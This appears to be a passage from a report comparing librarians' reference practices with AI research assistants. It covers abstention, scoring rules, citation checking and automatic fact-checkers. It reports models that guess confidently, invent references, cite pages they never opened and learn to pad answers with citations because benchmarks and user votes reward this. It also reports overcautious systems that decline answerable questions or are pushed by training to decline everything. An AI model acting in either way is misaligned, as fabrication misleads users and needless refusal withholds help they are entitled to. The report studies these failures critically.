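Before finishing an answer, an assistant could search for evidence against its own conclusion. For the turmeric question, it might look for trials that found no benefit, and report the outcome of that search even if it found no such trials. A deep research agent already runs dozens of searches, so a few more would add little time or expense. The studies above don't show how well this would work. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a search tool but didn't tell it to look for disagreement, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested products as the companies offered them.

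*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* describes a test of a system that searches more widely by writing its own queries and then following citation links from the papers it finds. The system found roughly ten times the share of target papers that a plain keyword search did, but the test didn't separately measure how well it found contrary evidence.

The assistant also has to read what it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on 50 outdated claims about sport. When the model gemma-4-31b had to pick the relevant Wikipedia page from a list of search results, it endorsed the outdated claim 14 times, each time without opening a page. It never made this mistake when the same page was already in its prompt. A program could therefore open the most relevant pages automatically instead of leaving that choice to the model.

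Finally, an assistant could attach a record of its search, as systematic reviews already do. The record might read: "Searched PubMed and Semantic Scholar on 5 December 2026 for trials of oral turmeric in knee osteoarthritis. Found 31 papers, read 12 in full and 9 as abstracts. The newest is from March 2025." The software should compile this from its log, because Jinadu and colleagues' results suggest that a model's own account of its choices is unreliable. The study of Asta's citations found that it doesn't show users all the relevant papers it found. None of these studies tested whether a search record helps readers, and the record wouldn't improve the selection by itself. But a librarian would notice from the record above that the assistant hadn't searched for "curcumin".

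## Admitting uncertainty and referring people elsewhere

When a search hasn't produced a good answer, a librarian or an AI assistant can either guess or admit that they don't know and suggest someone who might.

### The rules on referral

RUSA wants library workers to refer questions that are beyond their organisation's scope, and individual libraries have more detailed rules. Marx Library, at the University of South Alabama, trains its desk staff to refer a question if they can't answer it, if they are uncomfortable with their ability to answer it, or if the person says they need more. The staff also refer complicated medical and business questions. Under the American Library Association's business guidelines, staff should refer questions beyond their competence.

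Staff may be reluctant to refer a question if it feels like admitting defeat. The University of Illinois Library's *Reference Referral Policy* (2021) therefore states that a referral "does not represent a failure" by the person who makes it. Under the policy, one person can hand the question over and stop working on it, or several can pass it back and forth, each contributing what they know. The man with the turmeric question got something in between, because the librarian looked up warfarin for him and also suggested a pharmacist.

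For questions that nobody can answer firmly, *The Consumer Health Reference Interview and Ethical Issues*, a guide for librarians who handle health questions, recommends explaining, where appropriate, that medical information goes out of date quickly and that experts don't always agree on how to diagnose or treat a disease. Librarians should also recognise when they have reached the limits of their collection and tell the person so.

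### The 55 percent rule

Peter Hernon and Charles McClure tested what librarians do in practice in a 1986 study that librarians argued about for decades. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) describes the method. Library science students posed as users at 26 public and academic libraries that received US government publications. At each library, they asked reference librarians seven questions and government documents librarians eight. The students asked only for facts or particular publications, and the libraries should have held the sources needed to answer.

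The librarians answered 241 of the 390 questions correctly, or 62%. In 96 of the 149 failures (64%), the librarian gave wrong information. In another 30 (20%), the librarian said "don't know" and ended the conversation, and in 23 (15%) the librarian wrongly claimed that the library had no source with the answer. Librarians referred the student elsewhere in only 17% of all interactions. They spent only three to five minutes on the average question.

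The famous 55% figure is based on several covert tests. Hernon and McClure combined this one with earlier tests in which 50% to 62% of answers were correct, and proposed that librarians correctly answer about 55% of factual and bibliographic questions. They then asked whether reference services deserved so much money and staff time, a question that was poorly received.

One objection was that the test questions were unrepresentative. In *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services*, Whitlatch (1989) surveyed librarians and users after 257 real exchanges at five academic libraries in California. Only 11.3% of the questions asked for a specific fact, and 18.0% were about a particular publication. Most of the others were requests for material on a subject or help with using sources. The librarians found factual questions less familiar than the rest, although Hernon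 and McClure considered them easy. Whitlatch also notes that the students asking the test questions didn't need the answers, so they could give few clues, and that they didn't encourage referrals. Accuracy was the only measure of quality, although users may also care about convenience or about learning to search.

*Alternatives to Deception*, a librarian's blog post, summarises a different objection that Andrew Hubbertz made in 2005. Different staff got different questions, so their scores aren't comparable. Test designers also drop the questions that almost everyone or almost no one answers correctly, which pushes the average towards the middle whatever the quality of the service. The same post describes a study of 351 chat transcripts at the University of Maryland, where librarians answered 91.72% of questions correctly. But 41% of those questions were about the library's policies and procedures,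 and only 3% were research questions, so the two results can easily both be true.

Hernon and McClure replied that they had examined only some aspects of reference work and that researchers using other methods had found much the same. Whitlatch mentions one such survey, covering 31 libraries, in which users reported complete success with 55.81% of their questions. The number is very close, but the survey counted a question as a success only if the user found exactly what they wanted and was completely satisfied. It didn't measure whether the answers were correct, and the match may well be a coincidence.

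The critics are probably right that the 55% figure is a poor measure of the profession as a whole, but their objections apply less to the breakdown of the failures. Hard or unfamiliar questions explain why librarians didn't have the answer, but not why they gave a wrong one three times as often as they said "don't know". Whitlatch herself thought that librarians should be more critical of their own expertise. The librarians in her survey reported knowing the subject well in only 51.8% of exchanges. She recommended that a librarian who doesn't know the subject offer "a source that might help" instead of an answer, and refer people to experts more often.

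### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −k. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). If k is 0, guessing never lowers the score. If k is 1, an assistant should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. If k is 3, it should answer only when p is above 0.75, and if k is 9, only when p is above 0.9.

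The right value of k depends on the question. The man's mother may waste some money on capsules if the assistant is wrong about whether turmeric eases knee pain, but she could end up in hospital if it is wrong about whether turmeric is safe with warfarin. An assistant that is 80% sure of both answers should probably answer the first question and decline the second.

The same scoring applies to Hernon and McClure's librarians, who gave 241 right answers and 96 wrong ones. At k = 3 their total is 241 − 288, or −47, so they would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" 390 times. They would break even at a k of about 2.5. A librarian can lower k by showing the user where an answer came from, which gives the user a chance to notice a mistake and so makes the mistake less harmful. An assistant can lower k in the same way by quoting its source, if someone reads the quotation.

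### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this scoring to explain why models so often answer when they shouldn't. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Models invent facts partly because of their initial training, when they learn to predict text. They can learn spelling and grammar from recurring patterns, but they can't infer a person's birthday from other facts about that person. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that the share of such facts a model gets wrong at this stage will be at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theory explains invented references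 less well. Authors publicise their papers, so most titles should appear many times, yet models have invented many references. In a later paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse place to store titles than a database.

Later training could teach the model to decline, but most tests discourage this because they set k to 0, giving a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that declines. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and models, so they tend to end up with models that guess. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give it less credit than an answer containing invented facts.

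Search reduces the number of questions a model has to guess at, but it doesn't change the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing convincing, a guess still scores at least as well as admitting uncertainty.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right but only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini would be far ahead if one point were deducted for each wrong answer.

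They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, as some school exams do, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and hold back when it isn't. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, which the 2026 paper uses.) But users hardly ever state a penalty, so the developer of a research assistant would have to choose one for them.

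The arithmetic is certain, but it is less certain that scoring is the main reason models guess. Neither paper tests this by training models under different scoring rules. People's preferences may also matter. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. If so, changing the tests would remove only some of the pressure to guess.

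### How well models judge what they know

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see how models respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers. The paper mentions no search tool, so the models were probably answering from memory. They generally declined to answer more often as the stakes rose, but not often enough. When the stated stakes were equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four had negative scores, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher.

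The experiment also tested a simple remedy in which the model answers each question twice, compares the answers, and declines to answer if they disagree. The table shows the effect when the question stated no penalty. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a penalty.

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
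|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed some right answers from every model, but it removed more wrong ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, it reduced right answers by 10 percentage points and wrong answers by 19, so it was worth using if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The other three models lost fewer right answers for each wrong answer avoided. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models.

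Researchers also ask models to state how confident they are, then measure calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. A well-calibrated model may still answer when the reader would be better off if it declined. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every question wrong, report 0% confidence each time, and be perfectly calibrated.

All four models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. A newer model may answer more questions correctly and still be overconfident on the rest, so it needs testing for both accuracy and overconfidence.

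### Different reasons for doubt

SimpleQA tests whether a model can tell which questions it can answer correctly. A research assistant can also be unsure whether its search found everything relevant, and even a complete search may turn up studies that disagree. If an assistant reports that it is "60% sure" turmeric helps, the figure could mean that it is relying on a vague memory of a review, that it could open only a few of the papers, or that four trials in ten found no benefit. The man would need to do something different in each case.

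When an assistant doubts its own memory, it can usually settle the question by searching. Doubt about whether the search found everything is harder to resolve, because the assistant can't see the papers it missed. It can report where it looked, try elsewhere, or refer the person to a librarian with access to other databases. When the studies themselves disagree, neither more confidence nor more searching will help, so the assistant should describe the disagreement, as the health librarians' guide recommends.

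People also confuse failing to find a source with the library not having one. The 23 librarians who told students that the library had no suitable source had missed one that was there.

Software can distinguish some of these cases. Fischer and colleagues designed the paper-reading component of MuninAI, the laboratory research assistant mentioned earlier, to report why it returned no answer. It may have read the whole document without finding one, been unable to open the file, matched the request to several papers, or found that the paper was outside the part of the collection the user had selected. Only the first reason gives the user information about the paper's contents.

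MuninAI can also detect disagreement between papers. For longer reports, it stores each finding as a separate record with the value, the unit and a supporting quotation. A program can then compare findings on the same question and flag conflicts that a model writing one section at a time might miss. This works best for measurements, but if two turmeric trials reported different numbers because they used different pain scales, someone would still have to work out whether they disagree.

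### Taking the evidence away

Removing the paper an assistant needs is a direct way to test whether it notices the gap. Fischer and colleagues chose 50 biology questions that each depended on one paper in the collection, 49 papers in all. They asked every question twice, once with the full collection and once without those 49 papers. They turned off web access so that the assistant couldn't find the papers elsewhere, and ran the test with three small open models.

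| Model | Right, paper present | Declined, paper present | Declined, paper removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 64% | 30% | 86% |
| Qwen3.8 | 54% | 42% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 34% | 80% |

The fairest measure uses only the questions that the system had answered correctly with the paper present. Without the paper, it declined to answer 80% to 89% of these, depending on the model, and gave only four wrong answers across all three models. The numbers are small and come from a test by the system's own developers, but they suggest that the assistant was mostly relying on the documents.

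The test with nonexistent papers described earlier gave each model the same 100 references and left web access on. The version using Qwen3.8 correctly refused all of them, and the one using Qwen3.6 refused 98. The one using gpt-oss-20b refused at least 72, and most of its remaining attempts ended without a reply.

The middle column of the table shows the drawback of this caution. The assistant declined 30% to 42% of the questions even when the paper was available. Results on the 199 questions described earlier suggest why. Qwen3.8 declined 55 of them when it had only the collection, although the collection contained the source for every one. With web access, it got 41 of those 55 right. Its refusals were a sign that it had failed to find or use the available evidence.

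MuninAI is cautious partly because its reading component must quote the sentence that supports an answer or report that it found none. Even so, in about 9% of the answers checked, the component had quoted a real sentence but misinterpreted it.

Declining more often doesn't necessarily make the remaining answers better. When Qwen3.8 answered the 199 questions from memory, it declined 4.0% of them. When it was given the five best-matching documents and couldn't search further, it declined 49.8%. The answers it did give were right 42.0% of the time, hardly better than the 40.3% from memory, so it had not become any better at telling good answers from bad.

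### What "I'm not sure" is worth

An assistant can answer with a warning instead of declining. People rely on whatever confidence a model expresses, according to earlier research cited in *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), so the warning affects how they use the answer. It therefore helps if it appears mainly on wrong answers. Otherwise, people may doubt right answers that carry a warning and trust wrong answers that don't.

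To test when models warn users, Sadi and colleagues gave five open models 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one with the key name removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" On 33.7% of the incomplete questions, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% of their answers to the complete questions.

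Of all the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Even when a question was incomplete and the model had to guess whom it was about, only 27.3% of wrong answers had a hedge, compared with 22.3% for complete questions. That difference could be due to chance.

The hedges that did appear were slightly informative. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. A reader who threw away every hedged answer would lose about a quarter of the wrong answers and about a ninth of the right ones, and the share of wrong answers would fall from 44% to 40%. If she also trusted the remaining answers more because they weren't hedged, she could end up worse off than someone who ignored the wording.

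The test may make models look worse than they are in normal use. The instructions called for accurate and concise answers, which could discourage hedging, and the models had no search and little or no time to reason. The two raters also initially marked many replies that only asked for the missing information as incorrect, although the study's rules counted these as declining to answer. Sadi and colleagues had to change 247 labels. A test whose scoring was checked less carefully could keep penalizing models for asking.

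A standard disclaimer under every answer doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appears under both. A specific warning is more useful than "I'm not sure", even when the assistant can't estimate its chance of being right. If the assistant says "I found one small trial, and it excluded people taking warfarin", the man knows what the evidence doesn't cover and that he should ask a pharmacist about it.

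### Teaching a model to decline

The obvious way to train a model to decline is to use the earlier scoring as its reward, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −k for a wrong answer. Answers that are likely to be wrong then lower the average reward, so the model should learn to avoid them. But it may learn to decline everything, since that avoids all mistakes and may be the quickest way to a better score if most of its early answers are wrong. Developers therefore need to count how many right answers the training loses as well as how many wrong ones it prevents.

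GPT-5-mini's results allow a rough estimate of how often it declines questions it could have answered correctly. It declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions when the question stated no scoring rule, but only 1.5% when told to make its best guess. Guessing raised its right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. So about one in ten of its refusals had been needless, which seems reasonable given how many wrong answers the others prevented. The questions were very hard for this model, though, and on easier ones a larger share of its refusals would probably be needless.

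Training for other purposes can weaken a model's ability to decline questions it can't answer. Fischer and colleagues describe AbstentionBench, a collection of more than 35,000 questions that have no answer because they are too vague, rest on a false premise, or concern something nobody knows. Training models to reason more made them about 24% worse at declining such questions. Fischer and colleagues also cite a medical study in which giving models an explicit option to decline helped much more than a larger model or a cleverer prompt. Adding this option requires no retraining, so developers could try it first.

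### Handing a question to a person

A good referral gets people closer to an answer than "I don't know" does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, "I don't know" earns 0, and a referral earns r. An assistant that can refer people elsewhere should then answer only when its chance of being right is above (r + k)/(1 + k). If k is 3, the threshold is 0.75 when no referral is possible. When a librarian who can probably help is available, r might be 0.6, which raises the threshold to 0.9. If the library is closed until Monday, r might be 0.2 and the threshold 0.8. The assistant should therefore answer fewer questions itself when a librarian is available.

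Library chatbots are well placed to refer people elsewhere because their libraries have staff. During opening hours, a chatbot can pass the conversation to a librarian. At other times, it can give the person the reference email address and the hours when a librarian will be available, as Marx Library tells its desk staff to do with general questions when no librarian is on call. It should take contact details and hours from a list the library maintains, since an invented phone number would be worse than no referral.

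The Illinois policy's two arrangements would both work for a chatbot. It could hand over a question about a disputed fine entirely. With a research question, it could pass on the papers it had found and let the librarian judge whether the search was good enough. In either case, the librarian needs to see what the person wanted, where the chatbot searched and what it couldn't settle. Otherwise the person has to repeat the whole interview. The chatbot should also ask before passing on personal details, such as the medicines someone's mother takes.

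The AI tests above don't measure how well a system makes referrals. Kalai and colleagues' scoring and Fischer and colleagues' tests with missing papers give an assistant that declines and names the right specialist the same score as one that just declines. Counting referrals wouldn't be enough either. Hernon and McClure's figure of 17% doesn't show whether those were the right questions to refer, or whether the students would have got an answer at the next desk.

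A library could check its chatbot's referrals by adapting the covert tests used on reference librarians. Staff would write some questions that the chatbot should be able to answer and some that it shouldn't, ask it all of them, and follow up every referral. They could then count the questions it wrongly tried to answer, the ones it referred unnecessarily, and the referrals that would have sent people to the wrong place. *Alternatives to Deception* objects to covert tests because they deceive librarians and waste their time. Deceiving a chatbot isn't a concern, but the librarians who receive its referrals should know that a test is under way.

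## Whether readers check the sources they are given

A citation can protect a reader from a mistake only if somebody looks at the source. The librarian and the man with the turmeric question looked at the review together, but someone using an AI assistant gets a link and decides alone whether to open it.

### How often people open the links

Most people don't open the sources they are given. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed nearly 69,000 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to share their browsing. When Google put an AI-written summary above the results, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

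The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* has a small error in its title. Pew counted visits, not users, as the Pew sentence quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* shows. The share of people who sometimes click such a link could be much higher.

The summaries may not have caused the whole drop from 15% to 8%. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports both rates, makes no causal claim because nobody assigned the summaries at random. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran more than 11,000 queries and got AI results for 49% of questions but only 4% of searches for a particular website. People looking for a website naturally click on it, so some of the drop probably comes from the type of search.

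Chatbot users check sources a little more often. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over and clicked ChatGPT's references most often, at about 22% and 12% respectively. Users were highly satisfied with nearly all the chatbots, including Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

Researchers skip checks too. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference records without checking them, and 13 of 75 said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 said they didn't check references thoroughly. The samples are small, and respondents may understate these habits.

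Sometimes the AI hasn't opened the cited page either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured what share of the links in its reports each of five AI research systems had opened while writing. Claude Opus 5.5 had opened between 0.2% and 2.3%, depending on the set of questions. The paper reports percentages for four of the systems, and the highest was 30%. The systems had usually seen at least an extract from each page in their search results.

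### What citations do to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask GPT-4 ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citation, one citation or five. Some people got the top web results for the answer as citations, while others got web addresses taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Trust averaged 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

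According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for random citations is weaker than this suggests. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, trust was 0.39 points higher with relevant citations and only about 0.13 points higher with random ones. The smaller difference could easily be chance, since the random group had roughly 900 ratings.

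People in this study could check a citation by resting the mouse on it to see the address, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). They trusted those answers less than the ones they didn't check. Checking may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked answers they already doubted.

Li and Aral's experiment is much larger, with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read real AI summaries from Google on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules, then rated their trust in them on a seven-point scale. Adding reference links raised trust, and broken links or invented references raised it just as much. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, found lower trust for random citations than for relevant ones. The results may differ because a link from someone else's question can look plainly out of place, while an invented reference usually looks right.

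When Li and Aral's results are broken down by topic, the effect on trust is clear for only three of the nine, and participants rated the text but did not have to act on it. People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the page, so the links encouraged some checking. However, the people who trusted the AI most spent the least time evaluating what it wrote.

How often a chatbot cites sources is a poor reason to trust it. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate of any model in the study, at 84.7%, but was right 93.7% of the time.

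### PaperTrail

If people don't check sources because it is tedious, a better display might help. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does much of the matching for the reader. It splits the source papers and the assistant's answer into single claims and pairs those that agree. Clicking a claim in the answer shows the matching claim from a paper and the evidence for it. Red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out, which ordinary citations don't reveal.

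They tested it on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. All but two had a master's degree or doctorate, and 21 used language models daily or weekly. Each person did two tasks with the same four papers on Mars exploration, which none of them knew well. In one task, they edited a 300-word AI draft comparing the papers. In the other, they treated one paper as their own and edited an AI-written defence of it against likely criticism. Participants could question an assistant about the papers as they worked, and the suggested time was about 20 minutes per task.

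Each participant used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for the other, in random order. Even the simpler interface was better than a plain link, because clicking a highlighted sentence showed the exact passage behind it.

After each task, participants filled in questionnaires on their trust in the model, their confidence in the finished text and the interface's usability. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft survived. They counted the words each participant added, deleted or replaced, ignoring very common words. They divided this count by the length of the longer version and subtracted the result from 1, so the score runs from 0 for a completely rewritten draft to 1 for an untouched one.

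| Measure | Exact passages | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the finished text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail lowered usability and people's trust in the model, and chance would not easily explain either drop. People still kept about as much of the model's text, and the differences in reliance and confidence could be due to chance.

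Lack of time was the most common explanation. "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint," one participant wrote. Answers took about 90 seconds to arrive, and some people found the screen cluttered. Another participant made no edits and spent the session questioning the assistant to verify its answers.

That participant's case shows a weakness in the reliance score. Someone who checks a sentence, finds it sound and leaves it alone scores the same as someone who never checked it. Nobody graded the finished texts, so the study can't show how many errors people left in. The study also had no condition without sources, and with only 26 people it could have missed a moderate change in reliance. But it is good evidence that making experts more sceptical doesn't automatically make them rewrite what they doubt.

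### Whether specialists can check

The NASA researchers were short of time and working with unfamiliar papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gave people much better conditions. The study recruited doctoral students in fields such as public health and control theory, each of whom wrote six research questions in a specialty where they had already published as first author. Deep research agents from 2025 wrote reports on these questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

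The students then judged whether the published literature supported each of a sample of about 40 claims per report, which is harder than judging whether one cited page does. A quarter of the claims they saw were hidden tests with known answers. A few of these accurately stated a narrow fact. Huang and colleagues had inserted an error into the rest, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or crediting the wrong source. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to get full pay.

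The students judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained an inserted error. Only 23 claims had no inserted error, so at least 33 of the students' 56 mistakes were false claims they accepted. An ordinary report has fewer errors, so their accuracy on one could be quite different, but they would presumably still miss many of the errors it had.

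Huang and colleagues then had an AI checker judge the same claims and present its evidence wherever it disagreed with a student. The student compared the cases for the two judgements and decided whether to change the original one. After one round, 80.4% of the students' judgements were correct. Two more rounds with stronger checkers raised this to 85.3% and then 90.9%.

The students didn't simply defer to the AI checker. In the first round, it correctly disputed 40 of their answers on the test claims, and they changed 32. It wrongly disputed another 23, and they kept 19. But no comparison group took a second look without the checker, so some of the later improvement may have come from returning to the same claims. The procedure also sends only disagreements to the student, so the 16 claims that both the student and the checker got wrong in the first round stayed wrong.

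Checking the 944 claims took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim over all the rounds, and a single difficult claim could take hours. At that rate, a report with 200 claims would take about 85 hours to check. Huang and colleagues chose important and risky claims, so other claims would take less time. But few people who sign off on an AI-written report will spend even a tenth of those 85 hours checking it.

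A quick spot check may find no errors even when one claim in ten is wrong. At that error rate, a reader who checks ten claims at random and recognises every error she meets has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If she recognises 60% of them, which is within the range possible for these specialists, her chance is about 46%.

Citations give a reader somewhere to start checking, but checking can still be slow and unreliable. A rule that a person must approve each AI-written report provides little protection if that person has an hour and a list of links. The DeepFact results suggest that the hour would be better spent if software first checked every claim and presented its evidence where it disagreed with the report. The person could then settle those disputes and look closely at the few claims on which the conclusion depends.

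### Satisfied users and training on approval

Library chats suggest that many users wouldn't complain about bad answers, so developers may not be able to rely on complaints to find them. In *Comparison of Librarian and Patron Ratings of Synchronous Chat Interactions*, Owens and Brooks studied 710 chats from two US university libraries in 2019 and 2020. Patrons gave 86.3% of the chats the top rating. The two researchers, both librarians, scored the same transcripts against RUSA's guidelines without seeing the patrons' ratings, and put only 56.2% in the top band.

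In one chat, a patron asked for a good book about educating young people on protesting. The staff member replied that there might be articles in "the main search engine" and that there probably wasn't a recent book. The staff member didn't greet the patron, ask a question, or provide a search or link. The patron rated the chat 4 out of 4, but the librarian who scored it gave it 4 out of 12, the lowest possible score. In another chat, a staff member asked clarifying questions, explained where to search and linked to a sample search. The librarian gave that chat 10 out of 12, but the patron gave it 2 out of 4.

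Neither group's ratings measure accuracy directly. The librarians mainly scored conduct, so a low score doesn't prove that the answer was wrong. The patron ratings come only from people who chose to leave one. But the patron who asked about protest books had no way of knowing what a proper search would have found.

The same problem arises when developers train assistants on users' votes. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes from people who compared answers from AI models that can search the web. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win, but irrelevant citations helped almost as much (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. A model trained on these votes would learn to add citations, but the training would do little to ensure that they support its claims.

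People seem to be more careful with scientific questions. In *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. But a reader can spot such a mismatch without opening a source, so this finding doesn't show that anyone checked what the sources said.

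User approval still helps developers learn whether an answer was clear and addressed the right question. They should separately measure how well the cited sources support the claims, and shouldn't let high approval make up for citations that don't support them.

### Requests for works that don't exist

Unchecked references can also make work for other people. LLRX's *The Librarian as a Trusted (Human) Assistant*, written for law librarians, describes a notice from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which receives requests for records from its archive. In the notice, the ICRC warns that chatbots "may generate incorrect or fabricated archival references" and adds that a missing reference "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information".

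According to LLRX, the second statement suggests that some people trust a chatbot over the archive's own staff. That seems plausible, since the statement would hardly be needed if everyone accepted the staff's word. LLRX gives no count of such requests, so it isn't clear how common they are.

Invented archival references are especially hard to deal with because, as Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia says, "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist." A published book normally appears in catalogues and other people's bibliographies, so a librarian who can't find it there can be fairly sure it doesn't exist. But an archive may hold the only copy of a letter, perhaps in a box that nobody has fully catalogued.

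### Teaching people to check

Librarians have responded partly by teaching. *From Learning Tool to Teaching Partner* (2025) argues that librarians should be among the first to use AI tools so that they can advise others. LLRX recommends a three-step method from Hana Lee Goldin. Readers check first that the cited source exists, then that it supports the AI's claim, and finally that the AI hasn't misrepresented its context, for example by presenting one dissenting view as the consensus.

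For the turmeric question, the man would look up the review, read its conclusion about pain, and then see whether other reviews agree. The last step is close to lateral reading and is the only one that might reveal the five missing trials.

LLRX reports no test of whether people who learn this method catch more mistakes in AI answers. The indirect evidence is mixed. In Li and Aral's experiment, reference links raised trust less among people with a college degree, which suggests that education helps people resist them. But graduates also trusted the AI more overall. Many of the NASA researchers already understood why they should check but didn't have the time. The doctoral students had the training and a financial incentive, but still accepted many false claims. Teaching is probably most useful for the first two steps, which are often quick but may not occur to a beginner.

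Librarians also show people how they search. Owens and Brooks marked staff down for not doing this, but ratings from patrons suggested that patrons cared much more about getting an answer. Most users may therefore not rate an assistant higher for showing its search, and a developer who looks only at ratings might remove the feature.

### Exact passages and automatic checkers

Linking to the exact passage reduces the work of checking. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a version in which clicking a citation opens a panel with excerpts from the page. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, whereas explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two online experiments with a chatbot that analyses records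 such as visits to a website. Linking each claim to the analysis step behind it helped people's judgements of the claim's accuracy follow the evidence more closely, but the experiments did not measure whether people made better decisions.

Software can also do the checking. Huang and colleagues compared several checkers on 621 claims from research reports, including the hidden tests. The versions in the table all ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

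| Checker | Correct | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, which compares claims with short search extracts | 55.9% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a deep research agent adapted for checking | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

DeepFact-Eval processes whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them. Running it on GPT-5 raised its accuracy to 87.2%, and newer models would probably raise it further. At the prices in the table, checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232 one claim at a time or $42 in groups of ten, far less than 85 hours of a specialist's time.

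DeepFact-Eval's scores may be somewhat too high, because it was the checker in the last two rounds of the audit, so its arguments influenced the answers used to grade it. Huang and colleagues plan regular expert reviews partly to catch this kind of drift. Even by these answers, about one in seven of the claims that the GPT-4.1 version passed as supported was unsupported. If an assistant showed only a green tick beside each of those claims, readers would have less reason to open the source than if it showed only a link. A checker should therefore show the evidence for its verdict, as it did for the students, so that readers can disagree.
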